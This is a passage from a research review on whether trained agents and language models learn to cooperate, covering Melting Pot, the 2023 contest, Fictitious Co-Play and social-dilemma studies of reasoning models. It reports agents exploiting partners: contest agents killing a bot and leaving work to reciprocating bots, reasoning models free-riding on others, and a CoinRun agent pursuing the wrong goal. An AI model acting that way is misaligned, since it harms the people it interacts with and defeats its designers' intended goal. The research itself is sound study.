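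Critics of Soares have objected to each step of his argument. One replied that niceness occurs often and reliably in nature, so "contingent" would have been a better word than "unnatural". This is a fair correction, and it shows that kindness is not a fluke of one species. But it is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Animals that care for others mostly do so for relatives or long-term companions, and many inherited similar brains from common ancestors, so they are not independent tests of how a social upbringing affects minds in general.

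Another critic agreed that kindness will not appear by default but thought the details of evolution mattered little. Evolution's effects on human kindness now work through the design of the brain, so developers can study that design instead of repeating evolution's search. They may even reproduce parts of it without trying, since reusing one's model of oneself to predict others is a shortcut, and machine learning tends to find shortcuts. The critic also argued that an agent which already values altruism, and endorses that value on reflection, will avoid changes that would remove it. The period before that, when the agent has only partly taken on the value, remains difficult.

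A different reply, close to Cannell's idea, is to have the AI increase people's ability to achieve whatever they want. The AI would not need to learn what they want, which makes this a simpler target than human values. The objection is that the easiest way to make people more capable may be to change them drastically, including their goals.

These arguments are mostly about what minds in general would do, and one commenter complained that the question needed experiments. The experiments described so far do bear on Soares's first reply. Learners with selfish rewards found reciprocity, retaliation and extortion, which achieve some of what kindness does without any concern for the partner.

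### Why upbringing needs something to work on

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might acquire its motives, agrees with Soares that a blind, evolution-like search among agents that benefit from cooperating is a bad way to get kind AI. His own argument is about what happens within a single lifetime. He thinks children learn so much from the people around them because inborn drives make them want to. For instance, they copy the habits of people they admire, and the admiration itself depends on an innate response. A mind without these drives could grow up in the same family and learn exactly what everyone expects without caring about it.

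Byrnes regards indifference as normal and thinks compassion needs an explanation. For example, most people do not care whether a tree has an odd or even number of leaves, and nobody asks why. He concludes that equilibria in which agents benefit from cooperating can help keep the peace among them, but will not make an agent care about people if it does not already.

In a reinforcement learner, the reward function is the counterpart of an inborn drive. If Byrnes is right, developers who want real concern for others have to put some basis for it into the reward, and the training environment can only develop that basis. He hopes for a science that could predict a trained agent's desires from its drives and upbringing together. He does not propose to copy human drives exactly, because some may work only in a creature with a human body that grows up at human speed in a human family, and understanding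 them might lead to a quite different design.

Cannell concedes part of this, since the designers in his plan build in the connection between predicting others' wants and sharing them. Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks suggest that nobody needs to write the drive to care about others by hand. But the designers gave every network information about the other players' rewards, so they had decided in advance that agents should be able to care about them. Weis and colleagues got cooperation without changing the reward, but their agents seem to have learned to pressure each other and show no sign of concern for each other.

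In the strongest challenge to Byrnes, one reader argued that people learn much of their morality from others rather than building it on innate social instincts, and that language models already reason about unfamiliar moral questions with intuitions they must have picked up somewhere. Byrnes accepts that today's language models are basically fine, which he credits mainly to their having learned to imitate people. He does not expect this to last, because he thinks that reinforcement learning will increasingly influence what such systems do and that competition will reward systems that are determined and willing to bend rules.

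## Does learned cooperation carry over to new partners, new games and humans?

Whether an agent has learned a disposition or a strategy, it learned it with particular partners in a particular world. The fourth premise of the argument for growing cooperation is that the behaviour extends beyond both. This requires three kinds of transfer:

- **New partners.** The game stays the same, but the other players are strangers.
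- **New games.** The map, rules or payoffs change, so the agent has to work out what cooperating means there.
- **Humans.** The partners are people, who differ from trained agents in their habits, their skill and what they want.

Researchers have mostly tested whether agents trained from scratch cooperate with new partners. They have run far fewer tests with humans, and their tests of new games rarely go beyond new maps for a familiar game.

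### Why agents that train together fail with strangers

Agents that train only by self-play can come to rely on arbitrary conventions. For example, two agents walking towards each other in a narrow aisle can pass if both keep left or both keep right. Neither convention is better, so training settles on one by chance, and a partner from another training run may have learned the other.

If a kitchen task involves five arbitrary choices of this kind, and two separate training runs each settle every choice as if by coin flip, their agents will agree on all five only 1 time in 32, even though each agent coordinates perfectly with its own copy. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call agents from self-play "brittle and stubborn collaborators" for this reason. Training a whole population together does not solve the problem when everyone earns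 the same reward, because the agents tend to settle on the same way of playing.

When interests conflict, strangers can also exploit an agent. An agent that has met only cooperators has had no reason to learn how to respond to defectors, so Baker randomised how much his agents cared about each other. An agent can score highly in training and still have either weakness, so researchers have to test agents with partners the agents never trained with.

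### How Melting Pot works

DeepMind built a standard test of this kind. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, explain the need for it with a maker of self-driving cars. The company does not know whether its cars will be a few among many human drivers or most of the traffic, and they have to drive well in both cases. The test has four steps:

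1. Researchers train a group of agents, the focal population, in a game world called the substrate, which consists of the map, the objects and the rules. They can use any training method and train for as long as they like.
2. The testers separately train a background population of bots. They usually reward a bot for particular events, and sometimes connect several behaviours with a short script. One bot in Clean Up, for example, cleans the river only if other players are cleaning.
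3. The testers put focal agents and bots into the same substrate. Each combination is a scenario. The focal agents have never met these bots and cannot learn during the test.
4. They average the rewards of the focal agents, leaving out the bots, and rescale the result.

The rescaled score is

score = (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)

where R is the focal agents' average reward. R_low usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and R_high from an "exploiter", an agent that trained directly on the test scenario. A score of 0 is therefore about as good as acting at random.

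Scenarios also differ in who is in the majority. They test whether focal agents keep cooperating among a few strangers when they outnumber the bots, and whether they can adapt to the bots' customs when they are outnumbered. In one scenario of Allelopathic Harvest, four agents that prefer red berries join 12 bots that plant green ones, and the four do best by accepting a green field. None of the experiments on learning norms included a test like this. The 2021 version also filled every place with copies of one agent, to find out what happens when everyone behaves the same way.

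Melting Pot does not test transfer to new games. Agents train separately for each substrate, and a policy learned in one cannot simply be reused in another because their observations and actions can differ.

### What the tests found in 2021 and 2022

Leibo and colleagues tested three learning algorithms on 21 games and about 85 scenarios. They trained a selfish version of each and, except in zero-sum games, a prosocial version rewarded with the group's average. Overall, the prosocial agents scored lower than the selfish ones. In Stag Hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the prosocial versions of two algorithms did about as well as the selfish versions in training but scored closer to random agents when playing with strangers. They had learned only how to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them. In Clean Up, however, only prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

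The bots, however, earned more on average when they played with prosocial agents, which were trained on a shared reward. The exceptions were games about cooking and chemistry, which the prosocial agents had not learned to play well. If developers released prosocial agents, people would be in the bots' position, so the bots' earnings may matter more for alignment than the main score.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to over 50 games and 250 scenarios. Prosocial agents again did worse overall, but they did best in several social dilemmas, including Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma and two of the orchard games. In the cooking games, a game based on rock-paper-scissors and a version of Capture the Flag, all the agents scored close to random. The simplest algorithm rose from last place to first, probably because the researchers had added a component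 that rescales rewards during training. Scores therefore also reflect engineering choices that have little to do with social skill.

The rescaling can hide failures. In Coins, which resembles the Coin Game that LOLA agents played, random agents lose many points. Suppose a random agent scores −200, an exploiter 10 and a pair of steady defectors 0. The defectors' rescaled score is then 200/210, or about 0.95. Agapiou and colleagues looked at how the agents played and found that none had learned to cooperate. In one cooking scenario, a random agent did better than every trained agent because it stayed out of the bots' way.

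These were standard algorithms without careful tuning, and the researchers warn against treating the scores as conclusive for any of them. A good result in a Melting Pot game also doesn't always show that agents cooperate with strangers. *CoDreamer* (2024), for instance, trains and evaluates its agents in four of the games but leaves out the test scenarios because it studies cooperation within a team.

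### A contest that rewarded the wrong thing

In 2023, the Cooperative AI Foundation and Google DeepMind sponsored a public contest based on Melting Pot. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted more than 600 participants in over 100 teams. The teams submitted agents for four games: an eight-player prisoner's dilemma, Clean Up, Allelopathic Harvest and Territory, where players claim walls by colouring them and can remove each other from the game. Teams could study 22 scenarios in advance. The organisers then ranked 23 teams on 51 other scenarios that they had held back.

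Eight of the 23 teams scored above 1, which here meant that they beat the best baseline from the 2022 tests. *Beyond the high score* uses the same scale, on which a score below 0 means doing worse than the worst baseline. But the team in first place had not trained its agents at all. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game:

- **Clean Up.** The agents walk to the western wall and line up. At step 35, the two closest to the water become cleaners and the others only pick apples. A cleaner also goes to pick apples once it has seen enough other players in the water.
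- **Territory.** The agents start with a fixed sequence of turns and beams. A neighbour that does not perform it must be a bot. Later the agents break through walls to take over the bots' areas, and attack bots they can reach.
- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The agents collect the items that count as defection whenever they see any.

Another leading team also wrote rules for every game, and a third combined learning with strategies written in advance. Two more used reinforcement learning but rewarded particular acts. One gave its agents 0.75 points for capturing a wall and 1 point for killing another player in Territory. The other changed the payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma so that only mutual cooperation earned anything. Much of the contest's success therefore came from people specifying the behaviour they wanted or its reward, not from agents learning to cooperate through well-chosen training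 environments.

The hand-written entries did well partly because the games have simple rules and the teams could watch their agents play and adjust them. Trivedi and colleagues think that trained agents might beat hand-written ones in more complicated games. They also suspect that the held-back scenarios were too similar to the public ones for the contest to test generalization as strictly as they had planned.

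The organisers defined cooperative intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, but their ranking counted only the rewards of a team's own agents. High-ranking teams often left the bots with little reward, especially if they used hand-written rules. In one recorded episode of Territory, two agents from the same team killed the only bot, then shared its land. In a Clean Up scenario, the agents recognised each other by forming a line, started cleaning so that reciprocating bots would join in, and then left the work to them.

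These agents cooperated very well within their own group. A developer who trains a population together and rewards its average return could accidentally produce agents that treat people as these agents treated the bots. Counting the bots' rewards would make the agents' strategy less attractive, and the organisers now recommend several measures of welfare. But each additional measure requires another decision about what good behaviour is.

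A single ranking also hid large differences between games. Of the eight teams that the organisers analysed in detail, the top team did worst in the prisoner's dilemma. The two highest-ranked teams placed where they did because of their results in a few games. *Beyond the high score* (2025) profiles each contest entry's cooperative abilities instead of giving it one total. The contest's successor, *The Concordia Contest*, switched to language-model agents that interact through text.

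### Do varied populations help?

If agents fail with strangers because their training partners were too similar, varying the partners is an obvious remedy. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, varied the agents' social preferences using social value orientation, a concept from psychology that describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others.

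The researchers express the division as an angle. If an agent's own recent reward is r and the average of the others' rewards is r̄, the angle is

θ = arctan(r̄ / r)

An agent that gets everything is at 0°, equal rewards give 45°, and an agent that gets nothing while others gain is at 90°. If an agent gets 4 and the others average 1, the angle is about 14°. Each agent has a target angle and loses reward in proportion to its distance from the target:

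U = r − w × |θ_target − θ|

The weight w was 0.2 in HarvestPatch, an orchard game with separate patches of apples, and 0.1 in Cleanup. Groups of five agents, drawn from populations of 30, played both games. In uniform populations, all agents had the same target, either 0°, 45° or 90°. In mixed populations, the targets varied around a mean with a standard deviation of about 6° to 11°. The table gives the group's total reward and, in brackets, a measure of equality that is 1 when all agents get the same reward.

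| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| All at 0° (selfish) | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All at 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All at 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

The uniform altruists earned a lot in total, but a few agents collected most of it. Every agent wanted the others to have the apples, but someone still had to pick them, so most agents worked for the group and a few specialised in receiving the reward. These specialists depend on having the right partners.

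McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return, because a few high-scoring agents cannot raise it. In HarvestPatch, it averaged 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Cleanup, the averages were 14.4 and 4.2. They take this as a sign that agents in mixed populations had learned more general policies.

The evidence that variety itself helps is weaker than these averages suggest. In Cleanup, mixed populations with a mean target of 45° or less earned almost nothing, so variety did not help agents that cared too little about others. The researchers trained no uniform population at 75°, so it is unclear whether the best mixed populations did well because they were mixed or because 75° is a better target than 90°. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of targets went with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch when the mean was high, but made no significant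 difference in Cleanup.

McKee and colleagues' agents never played with strangers. The researchers inferred generality from how rewards were distributed within each population, which is indirect evidence at best. Their method also changes the reward, although the designers chose a mix of preferences rather than rewarding particular acts.

In a second study, *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021), McKee, Leibo and colleagues measured transfer directly in four games: HarvestPatch, a traffic game, a cooking game and Capture the Flag. They trained agents on between 1 and 10,000 program-generated levels, then tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, agents that trained on more levels did better on the new ones but tended to do slightly worse on the levels they had trained on.

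The researchers also varied the number of agents in a population from 1 to 8, and up to 16 in Capture the Flag. They measured how varied a population was by estimating how likely two randomly chosen agents were to act differently in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied, but this improved the agents' performance in only some of the games. Varying the levels therefore helped more reliably than varying the partners. However, new levels of HarvestPatch have the same apples and the same temptation to take the last one in a patch, so an agent that has learned to spare it has not necessarily learned anything about sharing water or keeping a promise.

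*Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) calls the relationship between varied preferences and varied behaviour "under-explored", particularly the mechanisms that let agents generalise to new partners. Weis and colleagues (2026) explain one such mechanism with an experiment in which a mix of learners and random simple partners led to cooperation. But the experiment covers only learners that trained together, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

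### People as partners

Strouse and colleagues tested whether varied training partners can prepare an agent for people. Their game was based on Overcooked, in which two cooks put tomatoes in a pot, wait for the soup and deliver it. Both earn the same reward for each delivery. The usual way to prepare an agent for people was to record human games, train a model to imitate them and let the agent practise with the model. Strouse and colleagues used no human data. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

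1. They trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so that each could settle on its own conventions. They saved three versions of each: untrained, half-trained and fully trained.
2. They froze all these versions and trained a new agent to cooperate with them. Since the partners could no longer learn, the new agent had to adapt to them.

The less skilled versions were essential. The table shows the average number of deliveries with partners the agent had not met in training.

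| Partner | All versions in training | Only fully trained versions |
|---|---|---|
| Model that imitates human play | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Unfamiliar self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent that has trained only with experts has not learned how to respond when its partner stands still or walks into a corner. Adding partners with different network designs helped only when the training partners did not include weaker versions of the experts.

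The researchers then recruited 114 people online. Each played 20 one-minute games with different agents in five kitchens. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with any other agent, including the one that had practised with the imitation model. However, the imitation model had learned from only half of 25 recorded human games, so a richer set might have made the older method more competitive.

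After every two games, the participants said which of their last two partners they preferred. They preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents to every alternative. They also preferred the agent that had practised with the imitation model to one from population play, although the two delivered about equally well, so score alone doesn't explain their choices. The way the agents moved may be one reason. A participant remarked that some partners seemed to know they had to move around the person, while others got stuck until the person moved out of the way. The Fictitious Co-Play agents moved most in four of the five kitchens and used both cooking pots about equally, as people did, whereas the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

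The experiment is good evidence that agents can learn to coordinate with people without having trained with any. But the agent gains nothing by letting its partner down, because every delivery earns both the same reward, so we can't infer much from the result about whether an agent that learned to cooperate in a social dilemma would treat people fairly. Strouse and colleagues also note that their method does not guarantee that the agent will act in its partner's interests or as its partner wishes, and that an adaptable agent could just as well help a partner who wants to harm others.

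### What training leaves undecided

Fictitious Co-Play works because its designers knew how people would differ from the agents' other partners in conventions and skill. When designers overlook a difference that matters, the agent may learn the wrong thing, even from a very large set of training situations.

The CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin, is the clearest case. *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, trained its agent on 100,000 levels with different layouts, but the coin was at the right-hand end of every one. Training on so many levels did not help, because reaching the end of any level also meant reaching the coin.

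Training needs little variation to separate the coin from the end of the level. In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, a few randomly placed coins corrected most of the failure, even though an agent that always ran to the end would have lost at most 2% of its reward because of them. Shah and colleagues placed the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level during training, and the agent then found coins anywhere in the level. Training therefore doesn't have to cover every case. A moderately varied set of partners could prepare an agent for partners outside that range, as training with the frozen cooks prepared agents for human partners.

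But cooperation has many more links of this kind. In a typical experiment, a partner that deserves cooperation can also retaliate, was made by the same developer, has the same body on the screen and shares the agent's conventions. The agent could learn to cooperate in response to any of these features. Ten such features, each present or absent, make 1,024 combinations. A designer can produce them by varying each feature at random, without listing them, but has to think of all ten features because any that is missed stays tied to the others.

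Breaking a link also works only if the reward then favours the right behaviour, as it does in CoinRun, where only the coin earns points. With selfish rewards, adding partners that cannot retaliate would teach the agent to exploit them.

Developers cannot break some other links before release. They can vary a simulated partner's looks and skill, but every episode takes place during training, and none gives the agent real power over people that they cannot take back. An episode that did would create the risk that the training is meant to reduce.

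One alternative is to let the agent keep learning when its situation changes. *CoinRun* describes an agent that kept learning in levels where the coin had moved, without any information about its reward there, and went for the coin. But it learned in the new levels themselves, so a social agent that relied on this method would already be dealing with people while it worked out what it should have learned.

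## Language-model agents: cooperation learned from text and changed by training

Most of the agents described so far began as untrained networks, so any cooperation they showed came from their training environment. Language models, by contrast, first learn to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, including apologies, contracts, advice columns and textbooks on game theory. By the time they face a social dilemma, they can already explain what a fair share is, and they often take no more than that share. Further training can strengthen, weaken or redirect these habits, but it doesn't have to create cooperation from nothing.

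Language models bring habits from earlier training, which makes experiments with them harder to interpret. If agents that began by acting randomly learn to spare the orchard, the cause must be their training environment. If language models spare it, the cause may be the text they read, the later training that turned them into assistants, the wording of the prompt or the rules of the game. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing some and holding others fixed.

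### Quick answers and reasoned answers

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested models in a single-round, four-player public goods game. Each player keeps its points or puts them into a common fund, which the game doubles and divides equally among all four. A contributed point returns only half a point to the contributor, so a player always ends up with more by keeping its points, although everyone's points double if all contribute. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that answers without a separate reasoning phase, contributed in 96 of 100 trials.

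The researchers then had the same model reason before answering. With five or six steps of reasoning, its rate of cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer lowered cooperation by 57.7%. The extra reasoning may not be the only cause, because GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest.

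Li and Shirado also compared four pairs of commercial models. In each pair, one model answered directly and the other reasoned at length. The table gives the number of cooperative choices in 100 trials.

| Direct model and reasoning model | Public goods, direct | Public goods, reasoning | Prisoner's dilemma, direct | Prisoner's dilemma, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96 | 20 | 95 | 16 |
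| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 | 2 | 96 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 | 93 | 100 | 96 |

Cooperation was lower with reasoning in every pair, but the size of the difference varied greatly. DeepSeek-V3 rarely cooperated even without reasoning, and Claude's cooperation barely changed. The Claude pair compares the same model with and without extended thinking, so some of the large gaps in other pairs may come from how developers trained the reasoning models rather than from the time those models take to answer.

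Softmax's informal poll with the red and blue buttons gave a similar result. Agarwal describes the quick answers as cached social policies, or habits, but adds that a large network can also calculate within a single pass, so a quick answer is not necessarily a habit.

Defecting in a single round with strangers maximizes a player's own payoff, so repeated play is a better test of whether the reasoning models are antisocial or just competent. Li and Shirado formed groups of four from GPT-4o and o1 and had them play ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less. Cooperation in groups with two of each began at 57.5% and ended below 50%. o1 mostly withheld its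 points, and the groups it joined earned less. It did not use its advantage to steer its partners into contributing, unlike M-FOS or the extortioners that Weis and colleagues trained.

### Paying to punish

The reasoning model o1 also punished less often than GPT-4o. In a game where a bystander can penalise, at its own expense, a player who has treated another badly, GPT-4o punished in 98 of 100 trials and o1 in 59. DeepSeek's reasoning model, however, punished slightly more often in this game than its non-reasoning counterpart.

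Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, let models choose whether to join an institution with sanctions. Seven copies of one model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and joined one of two institutions, each with a common fund that multiplied contributions by 1.6 and divided them equally among its members. Members of one institution could then reward or punish each other. A punishment token cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3.

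Punishment can make free-riding unprofitable in this game. If all seven agents join the sanctioning institution, an agent that contributes its 20 tokens gets about 4.6 of them back, so it loses 15.4 by contributing. If each of the other six members spends one token to punish a free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which is more than it saved by not contributing. The researchers gave the models no goal and no hint about how they ought to behave.

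| Agents | Average contribution out of 20 | Agents contributing 5 or less | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

People in the original experiment contributed 18.3 on average. The first two rows are models without a reasoning phase. They cooperated with hardly any punishment, so they seem to have had the habit before the game instead of learning it from sanctions. The reasoning models needed enforcement more and used it badly. At its highest effort, copies of o3-mini contributed more than at its lowest, but they earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. Each punishment token destroys 4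 tokens in total, and the copies evidently used enough of them to cancel the gains from cooperating.

### Selfish instructions and good institutions

The models in these two studies date from 2024 and early 2025. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested newer ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told every model to maximise its own points. In single rounds of four social dilemmas, all the recent models defected consistently, including Gemini 3 Flash with its reasoning switched off. The researchers speculate that developers now train even their quick models on reasoning written by other models.

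Only the older GPT-4o still cooperated about half of the time, though in the public goods game it kept its points in about 80% of cases. Li and Shirado had seen it contribute in 96% of trials of a very similar game, where a contributed point also returned half a point, so the payoffs can't explain the difference. The more likely causes are the instruction to maximise its own points and the step-by-step reasoning that Tewolde and colleagues asked for. A model that defects under such an instruction is obeying its user, and may be no more selfish than a person who bluffs friends at poker. The result is therefore much more informative about how agents could treat each other when each works for a different owner than about what the model would do without such an instruction.

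Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules around the game and left the models and their selfish instructions alone. They tried four kinds of institution:

- **Repetition.** The same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds. With their payoffs for the prisoner's dilemma, permanent retaliation deters defection at any probability above 50%.
- **Reputation.** Players meet new partners each time and see the partner's recent record. In a second version they also see the records of the partner's earlier partners.
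- **Mediation.** Players can hand their choice to a mediator, which follows a published plan that depends on how many others have done the same.
- **Contracts.** Players can agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and the game enforces them.

For the last two, the models wrote proposals and voted on which one to use. In the table's rescaled payoffs, 0% is what players get if everyone defects and 100% is what they get if everyone cooperates. Selection means that, at each of 1,000 steps, the researchers increased the population share of the models that earned more than average.

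| Institution | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not measured |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 23% | not measured |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Selection pressure removed the last cooperators from the game without institutions, but the same pressure produced nearly full cooperation once an institution was in place, which is the goal of environment design. The cooperation looks like a conditional strategy, since the models mostly justified their choices in writing by their own payoff and by equilibrium play. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under all four institutions, so another population may not cooperate.

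Tewolde and colleagues prefer this approach over training kinder models because training works only if every developer and user chooses to apply it. Contracts and mediators have a similar weakness, since someone must enforce the payments and run the mediator honestly. Repetition needs neither, so its 99% is more striking, though it reached only 59% while all the models were equally common.

Models handled reputation worst. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record, the reverse of indirect reciprocity.

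### What post-training adds to a pretrained model

None of these tests can show which habits a model learned from text and which it acquired afterwards. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) could, because it used seven families of small models whose developers had published several stages of the same model: the pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text; a version that has also learned from demonstrations of good answers; and a version trained further on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200 rounds of seven social dilemmas. Their prompts gave a 99% chance of another round and told them to maximise their long-run points.

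The researchers varied how much of the past the agents could see. They averaged the results over the six games with two possible moves, where cooperation rates are comparable:

| | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in cooperation when agents see 40 past rounds instead of 2 | −1.2 points | −8.1 points | −10.9 points |
| Cooperation in the donation game, 40 rounds visible, highest benefit | 54% | 16% | 12% |
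| Cooperation in the public goods game, 40 rounds visible, highest benefit | 60% | 43% | 42% |

A longer record lowered cooperation in all seven families, both after demonstrations and after the later training, and most of the change had already appeared with the demonstrations. This may be because an agent that sees its partner defect cooperates less, the partner responds in the same way, and neither readily returns to cooperation.

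The pretrained models in the table may have had little natural kindness for training to destroy. In the donation game, where each agent can give up some of its own payoff to help two others, their rate of cooperation stayed between 53% and 54% while the total benefit of a donation fell from 2.4 times what the donor gave up to 1.1 times. A rate near one half that doesn't change with the stakes could come from models choosing almost at random. In other games they did respond to the payoffs, cooperating less when volunteers had to give up more. Training may have made the models better at seeing which choice the payoffs favor, much as reasoning did.

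Later training can also raise cooperation. In one model family with seven available training stages, reinforcement learning on following instructions increased cooperation in both single decisions and repeated games. However, the models' cooperation still fell more than the pretrained model's when they saw a longer record.

In a version of the known-last-round test, the researchers showed models the same records of past play and told them either that the current round was the last or that another would almost certainly follow. In the public goods game, the models contributed 73.7% of the time in the last round, when opportunists would have stopped, and 73.2% when they expected more rounds. On average, records of past play lowered contributions even in a declared last round, though the effect varied widely between families. These small models thus behaved more like reciprocators that respond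 to what has happened than like planners that look ahead, or they failed to grasp what a last round means. In a shared-resource game, however, the prospect of more rounds raised restraint from 44% to 59%.

Some models keep cooperating however much they remember. *The Memory Curse* (2026), which first described the effect of longer records, includes prisoner's dilemma runs that did not ask the models to reason. In these runs, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in essentially every round, whether they saw no history or 80 rounds of it. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation rate was 87% with no history, 99% with one round and 25% with 80. A designer who tested only short memories would have judged all three to be reliable cooperators. The results also can't show whether Gemma and Llama would respond to a defector, because they played against copies of themselves, which almost never defected.

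### Strategies handed down through generations

Developers can also keep a model's weights fixed and let its written strategies evolve. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) describes an early experiment of this kind using the donor game, in which one player can give up some of its resources and the recipient gets twice that amount.

Each generation had 12 agents running on the same model, and each agent began with 10 units. The experiment then followed these steps:

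1. Every agent writes a strategy in a sentence, with the goal of ending with as many units as possible.
2. The agents play 12 rounds in changing pairs. No two meet twice, so an agent cannot expect a partner to return a favour.
3. Before giving, a donor sees what the recipient last gave and to whom, what that earlier partner had given, and so on, up to three steps back.
4. The richest half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own versions.
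5. The process repeats for ten generations.

Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models. If every donor always gave everything, the average agent would end a generation with 30,720 units. Average resources grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined in all five runs with GPT-4o. With Gemini 1.5 Flash, several increases ended in a crash.

The rules, starting resources and selection were the same for all three, so the environment alone did not determine the result. Chance also mattered, as Claude's populations succeeded in three runs and failed in two. First-generation agents gave on average 44% and 47% of their resources in the failed runs, and 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold of initial generosity below which a population declines into mutual defection, as in Chiva Gil's populations with reputation.

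The environment may have contributed less than the term "evolution" suggests. In Claude's best run, selection favoured more generous agents in only six generations. But new Claude agents often wrote more generous strategies than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents wrote stingier ones. The researchers call this anecdotal. If it holds, each model's tendencies pushed the population in one direction at each of the nine handovers between generations, and the effects added up. Testing this would require placing new agents in a fixed population and comparing the strategies they write.

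The strategies became more elaborate over the generations. A first-generation Claude agent proposed giving 40% at first and then following the average of the recent donations it could see. A tenth-generation agent started at 62%, weighted the recipient's last donation most heavily, and gave less to anyone who had donated under 24%.

Vallinder and Hughes then added punishment, which let a donor give up units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude populations became richer and almost never punished. Gemini agents punished in about 14% of encounters, and their resources fell sharply. As with o3-mini, an institution that helps people cooperate did harm when agents used it indiscriminately.

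Seeing several steps of the past seemed to help in the donor game, since Claude agents cooperated less when they saw only the recipient's last gift. This fits the reputation norms that succeed because they distinguish justified refusals from unjustified ones. Tewolde and colleagues instead found less cooperation when agents saw more steps, although the difference was small compared with the variation between games. Their agents also played alongside other models, whereas every population in the donor game consisted of copies of one model.

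### Unfamiliar social situations

A language model can enter a new game by reading its description, so transfer to new games is much easier to test than in Melting Pot, where agents trained separately for each world. The 2024 Concordia contest was built to test this transfer. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) describes five kinds of situation: choosing a pub with friends, haggling over prices, forming a state, organising workers and appearing on a reality show. A game-master program receives each agent's attempted action, decides what happens and tells the players in words.

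Entrants wrote the code around a language model, such as its memory, its calculations and the prompts that guide its decisions, but did not train the model itself. The organisers removed any advantage from access to a stronger model. Entrants could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers ranked the agents on ones they had held back. As in Melting Pot, the agents sometimes made up most of the group and sometimes joined a majority of strangers, who might be naively altruistic, stubborn or willing to cooperate only if others did. The five best agents then played each other to decide the winner.

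Agents were moderately successful at negotiating but did much worse when they had to persuade others or enforce a norm. Human text is full of arguments and reprimands, so this suggests that learning about cooperation from text may not be enough.

The contest avoided a fault of its predecessor, whose winners could exploit the bots. Its organisers chose scenarios in which an agent does well only by finding gains for everyone, and they scored the share of players that cooperated. The contest therefore tests ability, because an agent that cooperates because it cares about the others gets the same score as one that cooperates because the scenario offers nothing better.

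### Training one agent to persuade the others

Changing a model's weights is the more direct way to alter its disposition. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one game and tested it in another. In the training game, two teams of five play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team's members speak in turn, then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gains 3 points; if both defect, each team loses 3; and a team that defects alone takes 6 from the other. Points in three of the rounds are multiplied by three, five and ten respectively, which makes betrayal more tempting.

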